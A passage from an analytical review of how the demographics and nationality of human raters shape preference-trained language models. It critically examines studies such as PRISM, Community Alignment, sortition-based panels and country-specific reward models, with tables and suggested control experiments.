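Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some were reversed in another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred in data from Reddit and from LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots, but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly disliked refusals, whereas HH-RLHF's raters preferred a model that deflected unethical requests. These differences may be due to who the raters were, but the datasets also differed in their prompts, answers and purpose.

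PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same invitation to discuss something related to their values, but the candidate answers varied in different ways. In PRISM, answers about abortion or religion differed mainly in whether the model engaged with the question at all. Raters liked neutral, substantive answers and disliked both firm opinions and refusals to express a view. In Community Alignment, the answers differed more in content, for instance between optimism and criticism. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how each team generated the candidates. A devout rater and an atheist in PRISM might both have picked the only answer that engaged with religion, and so appeared to agree about religion when the candidates gave them no chance to disagree.

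Raters can also have strong preferences that have nothing to do with their values. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant, which would look like a tilt against environmentalism that no rater had intended.

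Movva and colleagues also measured how much individual raters in Community Alignment differed. Raters varied nearly twice as much in their preference between paragraphs and lists as in any other preference measured, with an estimated 18 per cent preferring paragraphs against the general trend. Some preferences also varied with country, gender and politics. But the analysis left out all non-English prompts, which make up most of Community Alignment, so it may have missed the sharpest cultural differences. The named features also captured only about two-thirds of what a reward model could predict about raters' choices across the datasets.

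### What else changes with the country

Replacing American raters with Indian ones in Community Alignment can also change the language, because part of the Indian pool worked in Hindi. Language can affect both the candidate answers and how raters react to them. Zhang and colleagues found that some models give more traditional answers in Hindi than in English. If a model trained on the Hindi data gave more traditional answers, the cause might be the raters' preferences or a more traditional set of answers to choose from.

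The Indian and American raters also differ in age. In the full sample, 74 per cent of the Indians were between 18 and 34, compared with 42 per cent of the Americans, and 69 per cent of the Indians were men. Zhang and colleagues built balanced subsets, 2,215 people in all, to correct such imbalances. But they matched each subset to its own country's population of AI users, so the subsets still differ in age. In the balanced American subset 40 per cent are under 35, compared with 67 per cent in the Indian one. Since raters in HUMAINE were divided mainly by age, a difference between the resulting models could be due to age rather than culture.

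Education and English, by contrast, make the two countries' raters more alike than their populations are. About 82 per cent of the Indian raters had completed post-secondary education, compared with 77 per cent of the Americans, and the Indian figure is far from typical of the country. Zhang and colleagues had hoped to balance education too but found it the hardest trait to control, partly because of the English requirement. PRISM's participants similarly all spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans white, Western and educated. Swapping raters between countries in either dataset therefore tests a smaller difference than the one between the countries' populations.

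If researchers combined datasets, taking American raters from PRISM and Indian raters from Community Alignment, the two groups would also differ in platform, pay, quality checks and the models that wrote the answers they rated. PRISM's short answers came from 21 models of 2023, and Community Alignment's came from one later model instructed to vary its values.

For a swap between the United States and India, Community Alignment comes closest to what researchers need. They could keep only the opening turns of the supplied prompts and compare the Americans with the Indians who worked in English, since both groups may have judged the same answers. They could then weight the raters so that the two pools match in age, gender and education. Even then, the Indian pool would include only people comfortable in English, and most of the questions would be about topics like travel and careers. If models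 trained on the two pools gave the same advice, researchers couldn't safely assume that the result would hold for Hindi speakers in Uttar Pradesh or for questions about grief.

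## Retraining on groups that rated the same answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to a clean rater swap. They had people from different social groups rate answers from one shared pool, then trained a separate model on each group's ratings. The subject was gender, which is more divisive than the travel and career questions in Community Alignment. The groups' models differed, but Ali and colleagues measured the models' toxicity and emotional awareness, not value tilts such as a preference for secular over traditional values.

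### How ratings became models

Between September 2024 and January 2025, Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. They took prompts that mention gender, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", from collections designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an open chatbot without the usual safety filtering, wrote the answers under five conditions. It was either given no instruction or told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. Raters therefore saw a wider range of views than PRISM's participants did.

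Ali and colleagues chose 1,761 answers and had software translate them into German. Each participant rated five randomly drawn answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings. Everyone first read the same definitions, which described emotional awareness as the ability to "correctly identify and consider the user's emotions". The researchers excluded about a quarter of the recruits for failing attention checks, rushing, or giving an answer the same rating on all five qualities.

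The groups rated answers from a shared pool, but not all the same ones. The 138 Black participants supplied 690 ratings per quality, so with random assignment they would have covered only about a third of the pool. Ali and colleagues used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison, which limits the White training set to 690 as well. If they drew those at random, only about a third of the answers in the Black set would also appear in the White one. Chance differences in the answers could account for part of any gap between the two models. The problem is smaller for the 208 conservatives and smaller still for men and women, with more than 500 of each.

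Ali and colleagues then turned the ratings into the pairs that DPO needs. According to the supplement, the answer in each pair that participants rated higher on the target quality was accepted, and the other was rejected. For toxicity the order must have been reversed, since training made the models less toxic. The supplement doesn't explain how the answers were matched. With five random draws from 1,761, hardly anyone would have rated two answers to the same prompt, so most pairs must compare one person's rating with another's. An answer that a generous rater gave a 4 can then be accepted over one that a strict rater gave a 3, even if both people would have preferred the second answer.

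The participants judged how toxic each answer was, not which answer they would rather receive, and the researchers decided that less toxic was better. A man who enjoyed a rude answer but rated it as toxic would still have helped train the men's model away from rudeness.

Ali and colleagues repeated every experiment on seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. All seven were chatbots that other developers had modified to refuse less, so there was plenty of toxicity for retraining to reduce. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked whether the answer was emotionally aware. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its ratings 85 per cent of the time.

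### The size of the gaps

The model trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than the one trained on conservatives' ratings, which means the judge found about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. The White raters' model scored 0.046 higher than the Black raters' model, and the women's model scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than the men's. All three differences are averages over the seven starting models and are statistically significant. Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the three comparisons on the quality that a group's model had not been trained for.

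The table sets these gaps beside the effects of other choices in the same study. A negative number means less toxicity.

| Comparison | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 | Not significant |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Not significant | +0.049 |
| White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' | Not significant | +0.046 |
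| Training on all toxicity ratings instead of no training | −0.242 | +0.068 |
| Training on all emotional-awareness ratings instead of no training | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| Keeping every toxicity rating instead of the majority's | −0.084 | Not reported |
| Five-point toxicity scale instead of a binary one | −0.044 | Not reported |
| DPO instead of GRPO, training on both qualities | −0.139 | +0.055 |

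For toxicity, the choice of raters mattered less than the technical choices. The gap between the women's and men's models is about a seventh of the overall effect of toxicity training, and well under half of the loss from majority voting. By contrast, training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the political and ethnic gaps are each more than half that size. Random errors by the judge would shrink the gaps and the overall effect alike, so these proportions are more trustworthy than the raw numbers.

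The p-values take account of differences among the seven starting models, but all seven learned from the same sample of people. Ali and colleagues did not train models on random halves of a group, so they can't show that another 138 Black raters would produce a similar gap. Their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, give a rough idea of the noise. The White raters' version of Qwen3-14B answered 61.4 per cent of the questions correctly and the Black raters' version 58.8 per cent. For a small WizardVicuna model, the Black raters' version led by 2.9 points. Opinions about emotional awareness can hardly explain either result, and across the seven models the differences nearly cancel out. A gap of a few points in a single model therefore means little, though the average over seven is more reliable. (Two of the seven scored no better than guessing before any of this training, so they may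 not be much of a guide to larger models.)

The experiments on disagreement help to explain why technical choices had such an effect. Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers. Keeping every toxicity rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for taking the majority's rating and 0.146 for picking one rating at random. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But the full set also had about three times as many ratings, which alone might explain the larger reduction. The best evidence against that explanation is their run with averaged ratings, which lowered toxicity by 0.229 with just one score per answer. Majority voting also suits these data badly, because with about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, there is often no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why voting did hardly better than a random pick.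 Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed removed most of the data and lowered toxicity by just 0.039.

To test rating scales, Ali and colleagues merged the same five-point ratings into three categories, or into two after discarding the neutral ones. Toxicity fell by 0.225 with three categories and 0.198 with two. Coarser scales produce more ties, which can't be used as preference pairs, and having fewer usable pairs probably explains part of why toxicity fell less with coarser scales. People given only two options from the start might also have rated differently.

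The last experiment compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. When models were trained on both qualities at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020, while DPO raised emotional awareness by 0.084 and GRPO by 0.029. The comparison may have been unfair to GRPO. Ali and colleagues base its rewards on human ratings, from 1 if the rater strongly disagreed that an answer was toxic to 0 if the rater strongly agreed. But no human rated the new answers that models write during GRPO, and the researchers don't explain how those answers were scored. Either way, GRPO's effects were so small that a team using it alone would have had little to compare between groups of raters.

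### Whether every group pushed the same way

The gaps could mean that every group's ratings moved the models in the same direction by different amounts, or that some groups' ratings moved them in the opposite direction. Ali and colleagues compare the groups' models with each other but not with the untrained models, so which of these happened has to be inferred.

Training on either men's or women's ratings almost certainly made the models less toxic. The random-pick run used 1,761 ratings and lowered toxicity by 0.146, while men and women could each supply more than 2,500. If the women's ratings lowered toxicity by about as much as the random-pick run did, the men's lowered it by about 0.11. The men's ratings could have made the models more toxic only if the women's lowered toxicity by less than 0.035, and training on the unanimous answers lowered it by more than that with a small fraction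 of the data.

It is uncertain whether emotional awareness rose or fell in the Black raters' model. If the White raters' model gained the full 0.083, the Black raters' model gained 0.037. But each model was trained on at most 690 ratings, an eighth of the full set. If the smaller set reduced the White raters' model's gain to 0.04, the Black raters' model ended up roughly where it began, or slightly below.

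Much of what the models learned seems to have been common to both qualities. Training for emotional awareness lowered toxicity by 0.146, and training for low toxicity raised emotional awareness four-fifths as much as direct training did. Answers written for a believer in patriarchy probably rated worse on both qualities, and those written for an empathetic person probably rated better. Which group gave the ratings made a smaller difference, on the quality that group had judged. This fits models moving in the same direction by different amounts, although a non-significant difference on the other quality doesn't prove that the models were equal on it.

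A shared direction is much less surprising here than it would be for a value tilt. The researchers decided in advance which end of each scale was better, and the raters only had to recognise it. Neither end of the secular–traditional dimension is better by definition. If a team asked people in Ohio and Uttar Pradesh which condolence they would want to receive, the raters themselves would set the direction, and the two groups could easily choose opposite ones.

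### Lenient raters or different values

Black and conservative participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. Ali and colleagues attribute the differences between models to groups that "differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality". They may be right, but differences in how the groups use the rating scale could produce the same result.

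The rating differences come from a regression that controls for age, gender, country, politics and ethnicity. Black participants had 1.44 times the odds of White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. If half of White raters would give an answer at least a certain rating, about 59 per cent of comparable Black raters would. The odds ratio for emotional awareness was 1.27 for conservatives compared with liberals, equivalent to 56 per cent against 50. The paper's abstract gives the increase for conservatives as 27.9 per cent, but that is the figure for sensitivity. Men had 0.82 times the odds of women of giving a higher toxicity rating, equivalent to 45 per cent against 50.

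Leniency alone need not change a model. Suppose strict raters give two answers a 2 and a 4, and lenient raters give them a 3 and a 5. Both groups prefer the same answer, and DPO ignores the size of the margin. But leniency can hide a preference at the top of the scale. Two answers that strict raters score 4 and 5 both get a 5 from lenient raters, so the pair is lost. A group with many lost pairs would provide less training data, and its model would stay closer to the starting point, even if its members agreed with everyone else about which answers were best.

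Leniency would do more damage if the researchers had used a cut-off, such as counting "agree" or above as accepted, because lenient raters would then accept more mediocre answers. Ali and colleagues mention each rater's "accept/reject judgment", which might refer to such a cut-off. But if most of the answers were poor, lenient raters could have distinguished among bad answers that strict raters rated equally low. The regression can't show which group's ratings separated the answers better, because it only shows which group gave higher ratings.

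Black raters' higher ratings for emotional awareness and sensitivity seem unlikely to come from a tendency to agree with any statement. That kind of scale use would also have led them to call more answers toxic and stereotyped, but their odds ratios on those qualities were 1.02 and 1.00, practically the same as for White raters. Conservatives show a similar pattern. Both groups were generous specifically about emotional awareness and sensitivity, which could reflect either a lower threshold for calling an answer warm or a different idea of what warmth is.

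The result could also arise because conservatives and liberals differ in what they consider warm. The conservative participants may have found an answer in the voice of a Republican voter considerate, while liberals found it cold. A model trained on the conservatives' choices would learn to write such answers, and GPT-4o-mini might then give it a lower score because it rates emotional awareness more as the liberals do. In that case the model would have learned its raters' values accurately, and the lower score would be due to the judge's standard.

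*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) shows that telling LLM judges to rate as a member of a demographic group mostly moved all their scores up or down. On politeness, the judges' scores had started too low, so the upward shift brought them closer to human ratings. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved scores in the direction in which that group actually differed from the human average. Human raters may behave differently from prompted language models, but the result suggests that a change in average scores does not necessarily reflect a change in perspective.

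Ali and colleagues could separate these explanations with the data and models they already have. They could count how many usable pairs each group supplied, equalise the numbers, and retrain. They could also train each group's model until it had moved equally far from its starting point, much as Sana and colleagues did. If the gap then disappeared, leniency would be the likely cause. To test whether the groups have different ideas of warmth, they could ask Black and White participants to rate new answers from both models. If each group found the model trained on its own ratings more emotionally aware, the models would have picked up a real difference in values.

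Raters within each group also often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black raters. It was 0.38 for both men and women, so the gap between their models probably does not come from one group rating more erratically. These figures cover only toxicity, and agreement on emotional awareness, where the puzzling results are, could have been quite different. The figure for Black raters also rests on little data, because under random assignment only about a hundred answers would have had two or more Black raters.

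It is unclear how far the results extend beyond questions about gender. Men and women, and liberals and conservatives, have an obvious stake in that subject, so the gaps may be wider than they would be for questions about grief or a family shop. Ali and colleagues did not train separate American and German models. Country had no significant effect on the ratings of any of the five qualities, but the Germans read translations, and a "conservative" in Germany may hold different views from one in the United States.

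### Three groups rating every comment

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) had a fuller overlap in what its groups rated, and used a simpler kind of model. The study formed three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites, with five raters per comment. Two-thirds of the comments mentioned one of the two identity groups. All raters used the same definition of toxicity, "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion, and had passed a test on example comments.

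Overall, the pools rated comments as toxic at almost the same rate. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and didn't differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The pools disagreed more on individual comments. Each identity pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12 per cent of comments. Of those comments, 71 per cent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. The differences ran in both directions about equally often, whereas a difference in leniency would have pushed them mostly one way. This is therefore better evidence of a difference in perspective than anything in the ratings of emotional awareness. However, averages of five ratings are noisy, and some of the one-point differences would also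 appear between two random groups of control raters.

Goyal and colleagues then trained three copies of BERT, a language model that classifies text, one for each pool, to predict what fraction of that pool would call a comment toxic. The control model gave a score of 0.52 to a comment whose author supports "the LGBT cause" and objects to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The LGBTQ pool's model gave it 0.12. For a comment that listed homicide figures by race, the African American pool's model gave a score of 0.38 or more, about twice the control model's score. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples, which are among the most extreme, because the models disagreed on them. They don't report how much two models trained on the same pool would have differed.

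The researchers also tested the models on three sets of comments labelled by other people. They measured how often each model scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one. A model that guessed would do this half the time.

| Test set | Control pool's model | LGBTQ pool's model | African American pool's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| HateCheck, a test of hate-speech detection | 74.6% | 79.2% | 70.9% |
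| Civil Comments, the source of the training comments | 90.3% | 86.9% | 91.4% |

The LGBTQ pool's model did best on the first two sets and worst on the third, so no pool's data was consistently better or worse. The models also made different mistakes. The LGBTQ pool's model was better than the control model at telling harmless comments containing the words "queer" or "homosexual" from toxic comments without them. The African American pool's model improved on "Muslim" but got worse on "gay" and "queer".

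Changing the raters while keeping the comments, definition and method the same thus seems to have changed which comments a model classified as toxic, but hardly changed how many the raters called toxic. A classifier is an easier case than a chatbot because it only has to predict its raters' judgments, not write anything, and no set of candidate answers limits what it can learn from them.

The direction of a group difference may also depend on the material. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which women, on average, rated comments by Wikipedia editors as less toxic than men did, the reverse of what Ali and colleagues found with chatbot answers about gender. A developer who hired more women as raters to make a model less toxic might therefore succeed on one subject but make it more toxic on another.

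## Retraining on representative panels and on single countries

Gender and toxic comments are narrow subjects on which groups have obvious reasons to disagree. Other researchers have retrained models on ratings of more ordinary conversations, using raters who together resembled a whole population or who all lived in one country. Most of the retrained models improved on the researchers' tests. It is harder to tell whether the choice of raters caused the improvement, since training on almost any human ratings can make a model better at something.

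### A panel drawn by lot

Sortition is the selection of people for a public task by lottery. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often add quotas. They decide how many women, graduates or pensioners the assembly needs, then draw at random from the groups that meet every quota. Sana and colleagues used this method to select a panel from the people who had rated answers for PRISM. The panel had to match American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, so that a category with 20 per cent of the population would make up about 18 to 22 per cent of the panel. The largest panel they could draw under these quotas had 145 members. Each quota covers only one trait, so a panel can have the right number of Catholics and the right number of pensioners but too few Catholic pensioners.

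A simple lottery could leave some people with almost no chance of selection. Sana and colleagues therefore used a procedure called LEXIMIN, which raises the lowest individual chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. Suppose ten people volunteer, two of them devout, and a panel of four needs two devout members. Both devout volunteers are certain to serve, and LEXIMIN gives each of the other eight a one-in-four chance of filling one of the two remaining seats.

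Sana and colleagues call the model trained on one such panel the "hard panel" model, and the one trained on the whole weighted pool the "soft panel" model. Under soft weighting in the example, each devout volunteer would count fully and each of the others would count a quarter as much. The two schemes are closely related. Let π_i be rater i's chance of selection, L_i the model's average loss on that rater's comparisons (the quantity that DPO tries to reduce), and k the size of the panel. Averaged over every possible draw, the hard panel's loss is

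(1/k) · Σ π_i · L_i

which is exactly the loss that soft weighting uses. The soft panel therefore has the same demographic target as the hard panel, but doesn't depend on the luck of a single draw.

Sana and colleagues started from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. For comparison, they trained one model on all of PRISM, weighting every pair of answers equally, and another on feedback from the 230 raters PRISM's designers had marked as a representative American sample. They then tested the models against a public constitution, a list of 75 principles for chatbots that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers from best to worst.

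Among the 8-billion-parameter models, GPT-5.2 ranked the hard panel's model above the full pool's 61.8 per cent of the time and above the American subset's 57.6 per cent of the time. It ranked the soft panel's model above the full pool's only 52.0 per cent of the time. Each model's score in the table is the average number of the other four models that it outranked.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Average uses of each pair | Score at 1B | Score at 3B | Score at 8B |
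|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| American subset | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

### Representativeness or repetition

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the values of the public. The ranking fits that conclusion, but it could also reflect how often each model saw its training pairs. The trained models with less data did better, and they saw each pair more often because all the models trained for the same number of steps. The ranking held when Sana and colleagues shortened the training to match the size of the changes, but the hard panel's model would still have seen each pair about 12 times.

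The soft panel's result is the main reason to doubt that representativeness explains the hard panel's success. The soft panel's model finished much closer to the full pool's than to the hard panel's, although soft weighting has the same target as the hard panel and ten times as much data. If matching the American population were what helped, soft weighting should have brought most of the benefit. Sana and colleagues suggest that the hard panel beat the American subset because LEXIMIN protects people from scarce groups, but the soft weights come from the same lottery and should protect them too. The soft panel's small lead over the full pool may also have little to do with demographics, because soft weighting also corrects for how many comparisons each person supplied. In the full pool, people who supplied more had more influence.

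A fairly small control experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could draw several panels of 145 people at random from PRISM, without quotas, and train a model on each. If those models also beat the model trained on the full pool, the small dataset or the equal weighting of raters would explain the result. The spread among them would show how much the result depends on which raters are drawn. Sana and colleagues report no such models.

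They also report that the advantage of panels grows with model size. Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the soft panel's lead over the full pool doubled from 0.04 to 0.08, and the hard panel's lead over the American subset grew from 0.16 to 0.34. But the hard panel's lead over the full pool hardly changed across the three model sizes (0.49, 0.56 and 0.53), and the American subset's lead over the full pool shrank from 0.33 to 0.19. So the evidence for growth depends a good deal on which comparison one uses. The largest model also comes from a slightly older Llama series than the other two, so size is not the only difference.

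Only 56 of the hard panel's 145 members were in the United States. Another 27 were in the United Kingdom, and the rest were elsewhere. Sana and colleagues allowed this because they needed a larger pool to fill the quotas, which roughly matched the American mix of ages, religions and education. Yet the panel's model did better against an American constitution than the model trained on the American subset. Perhaps the constitution contains little that is peculiar to Americans, or perhaps GPT-5.2 mostly rewarded clear and helpful answers.

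The ranking also can't show which way a value tilt moved. Suppose the hard panel's model started recommending prayer to grieving people and the full pool's model started recommending therapy. GPT-5.2 might rank the two equally under a principle that chatbots should be supportive. And if one model did give more religious advice, the cause might be the topics its raters chose to discuss.

### Scoring every model against every country

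When researchers train one model per country, scoring every model against every country is a better test than checking only whether each model fits its own country better than before. The narrower test can mislead, because training on any country's ratings may teach a model something useful everywhere, such as answering the question directly. Researchers can arrange the full set of scores in a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each country.

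Suppose researchers train one model on raters in Ohio and another on raters in Uttar Pradesh, then measure how often each model predicts the choices of new raters from each place. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Model | Ohio raters' choices predicted | Uttar Pradesh raters' choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 65% | 60% |
| Outcome A: Ohio model | 70% | 65% |
| Outcome A: Uttar Pradesh model | 71% | 66% |
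| Outcome B: Ohio model | 70% | 60% |
| Outcome B: Uttar Pradesh model | 65% | 66% |

Each model's score for its own raters is the same in both outcomes, five or six points better than before retraining, so reporting only those scores would not distinguish the two outcomes. Each model's score for the other group improves just as much in outcome A but does not improve in outcome B.

The own-country advantage is the average score of models on their own countries minus their average score on other countries. In outcome A it is (70 + 66)/2 − (65 + 71)/2, or zero, and in outcome B it is (70 + 66)/2 − (60 + 65)/2, or 5.5 points. The subtraction removes any general superiority of one model, because that model's scores appear in both averages. It also removes the effect of one country's raters being easier to predict. Researchers would still have to compare the advantage with same-pool variation.

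### Reward models for seven countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues trained separate reward models on PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they regard as representing the majority view. They started from two finished reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which they call global because the training data came from no particular country. The experiments tested only reward models, so they don't show how a chatbot's answers would change.

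Oh and colleagues set aside 15 per cent of each country's raters for testing and measured how often a model scored the rater's preferred answer higher. Continued training on a country's own ratings raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy from 58.6 to 62.1 per cent, averaged over the seven countries. Tülu 3's average rose from 62.6 to 62.9 per cent, with gains in three countries, losses in three and no change in Chile.

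If national tastes were strong and the global models lacked them, both models should have improved. The pattern looks more like an older, weaker model adapting to PRISM's conversations. But Oh and colleagues scored each model only on its own country, so their results don't show whether the Chilean model would have predicted Canadian choices equally well.

The test sets are also very small. In a country with 30 raters, a 15 per cent test set is four or five people. The accuracies reported for Mexico are all consistent with a test set of 122 comparisons. If that is its size, the OpenAssistant model's nine-point gain there, the largest of the seven, amounts to about eleven comparisons. Oh and colleagues repeated each run three times with different random seeds, but that doesn't show how the result would change with different Mexican raters.

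They also looked separately at disputed comparisons, which the global model had got wrong by scoring the rater's preferred answer lower. After ordinary training on a country's ratings, the OpenAssistant models got 27 per cent of these right and still followed the global model in the rest. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that for every hundred comparisons, training corrected about eleven and made about eight wrong that had been right. The starting model clearly had a lasting influence, but many disputes may not have been worth learning from. For example, a Chilean rater who asked why not to cheat in an exam scored the two answers 94 and 93.

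Oh and colleagues' own method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization, is meant to concentrate training on what is distinctive about a country. It first discards comparisons in which the global model confidently ranks the rater's preferred answer higher. It then gives the remaining comparisons less weight the further the global model scores the rater's preferred answer below the other. At the standard setting, a gap of d points gives a weight of e^(−d), so a one-point disagreement counts 37 per cent as much as an agreement and a three-point disagreement 5 per cent.

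The method gives extreme disagreements less weight because they are often mistakes or faulty text, such as a reply about slices of cheesecake that breaks off into computer code. But this also reduces raters' influence where they differ most from the global model. If people in Uttar Pradesh strongly preferred religious condolences and the global model scored those very low, the method would treat their preference much as it treats the broken cheesecake reply. A team that wanted to learn how far raters can change a model should leave this step out.

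With tuned settings, the method raised the OpenAssistant model's average accuracy to 63.4 per cent. In a separate test, choosing comparisons with the global model's help scored 63.7 per cent, while keeping the same number at random scored 60.3 per cent. But the preferences this selection emphasises often concern tone, style or depth of explanation, according to Oh and colleagues, and these are not value tilts. With Tülu 3, the combined method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

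A test on survey questions comes closer to measuring values. Oh and colleagues had the reward models score the answers to questions from international opinion polls, then compared the scores with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, similarity rose from 83 to about 92 or 93 for Chile, Mexico and Canada, and fell slightly for Australia. They tested only these four countries, which they chose partly because the method had already done well there.

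It would be surprising if Canadian and Mexican opinions required the same nine-point correction. More likely, all three models changed in a similar way, perhaps by scoring the possible answers more evenly, which would bring them closer to any public whose opinions are divided. Oh and colleagues could check this by comparing the Chilean model's answers with the Canadian poll results.

### Ratings, personas and explanations

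Community Alignment has far more raters per country. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used it in *PLURAL* as a baseline for their own synthetic training data. They trained one copy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on ratings from India alone and another on ratings from Brazil alone. They tested both models on 900 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward the best performers. GPT-5 Mini scored each answer from 1 to 7 on one of nine cultural dimensions, and Agarwal and colleagues compared the average scores with those from a survey of managers in the same country.

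The Indian ratings brought the model moderately closer to India, but the Brazilian ratings didn't bring it closer to Brazil. Scores on this measure can move towards equality or towards hierarchy, but a model with extreme scores can come closer to India just by becoming less extreme, which would also bring it closer to many other countries. So the improvement for India is not yet evidence of an own-country advantage.

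Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PALMs*, trained models for all five of Community Alignment's countries from the same Llama model. They machine-translated the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian conversations into English, so language could not explain differences between the models. They also added personas to the ratings, which were short descriptions of each rater's country, age group, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, along with explanations of each choice written by another language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen received the persona, the question, an answer and the rater's verdict on it, and used personality traits, cultural dimensions, personal values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world to explain why such a person might have reached that verdict.

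Dey and colleagues tested the models with a personality questionnaire, questions about cultural norms, opinion polls and 23 moral questions from the World Values Survey. They combined the results into a single 0-to-1 score for how closely each model's answers matched those of people in its country. They also tested the models at intermediate stages of training, which helps to separate the effects of its different parts. The table averages the scores over the five countries, and every model in it received personas during the test.

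| Model | Average score | Gain over previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before retraining | 0.492 | – |
| After imitating the chosen answers | 0.595 | 0.104 |
| After DPO on chosen and rejected answers | 0.625 | 0.030 |
| With general explanations added | 0.643 | 0.018 |
| With explanations based on psychology and culture | 0.686 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, not retrained | 0.631 | – |

The explanations, which no rater wrote, account for about a third of the total gain. More than half of the gain came from the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate the answers that raters had chosen. DPO, which uses the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, added about a sixth. So the ratings seem to have helped, but the gain from them could still be a general improvement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no training on these ratings, scored slightly higher than the Llama models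 did after DPO. A more capable model can evidently do as well on this test just by answering in character.

Another result from Dey and colleagues suggests that some of the improvement was general. On a test of everyday social reasoning, where each question has one accepted answer, Llama got 72.9 per cent right before retraining. The American model with general explanations got 79.5 per cent, and the full American model got 80.2 per cent. Better reasoning about people would probably also help a model answer surveys on behalf of Italians or Indians.

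Of the four tests, the moral questions are the closest to the secular–traditional dimension. Scores on them rose by 0.18 to 0.26 in every country during the first stage of training. The five groups of raters made different choices, mostly about subjects like travel and careers, so it seems unlikely that each group separately taught its model its country's moral views. The training may instead have changed how the models answer surveys. For example, a model that gave nearly all its probability to one answer would match any divided public better if it learned to spread that probability across several answers.

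The explanations can also bring in ideas about a country that its raters never expressed. In one example, the Italian model had to explain why a young man chose one of two suggestions for a present and greeting card for a friend's baby. It linked the chosen card's wishes for the family to Italian values about close family bonds. But the rejected card also included a wish that the family would be "always united and full of love", so the explanation doesn't distinguish between them. On the personality questionnaire, the Italian model scored 0.51 after training on Italian ratings, slightly lower than before any retraining, and 0.72 with the full explanations. Almost all of that improvement must have come from what the language models already associated with Italians and with people of a given age or education.

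Personas also complicate the results, because they specify which country the model should represent. The Italian model might give Italian answers only when the prompt describes an Italian. To separate the effect of training from that of the persona, researchers could test each model with every country's personas and with no persona. If the Italian model answered like an Indian when given an Indian persona, its training would have taught it to follow personas rather than to give Italian answers by default.

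Dey and colleagues scored each model only against its own country. They also report no control model trained on an equally large mixture of ratings from all five countries, which would show whether Italian raters improved the Italian score more than raters in general. Comparing every model with every country would require hardly any new data, because the 120 personality items and 23 moral questions are the same everywhere. Each model could answer them once, and researchers could compare its answers with all five populations.

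A small own-country advantage in that matrix would still need careful interpretation because these five countries differed so little in Zhang and colleagues' survey. A model trained on French raters might match Brazilian views as closely as French ones simply because the two publics gave similar answers.

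## Fine-tuning on a community's texts or survey answers

The country models described so far learned from ratings of answers written by other models, and their gains were often small or hard to attribute to the country. As a positive control, researchers can train a model on text that directly expresses a community's values, though this is an easy test because the text usually takes one side.

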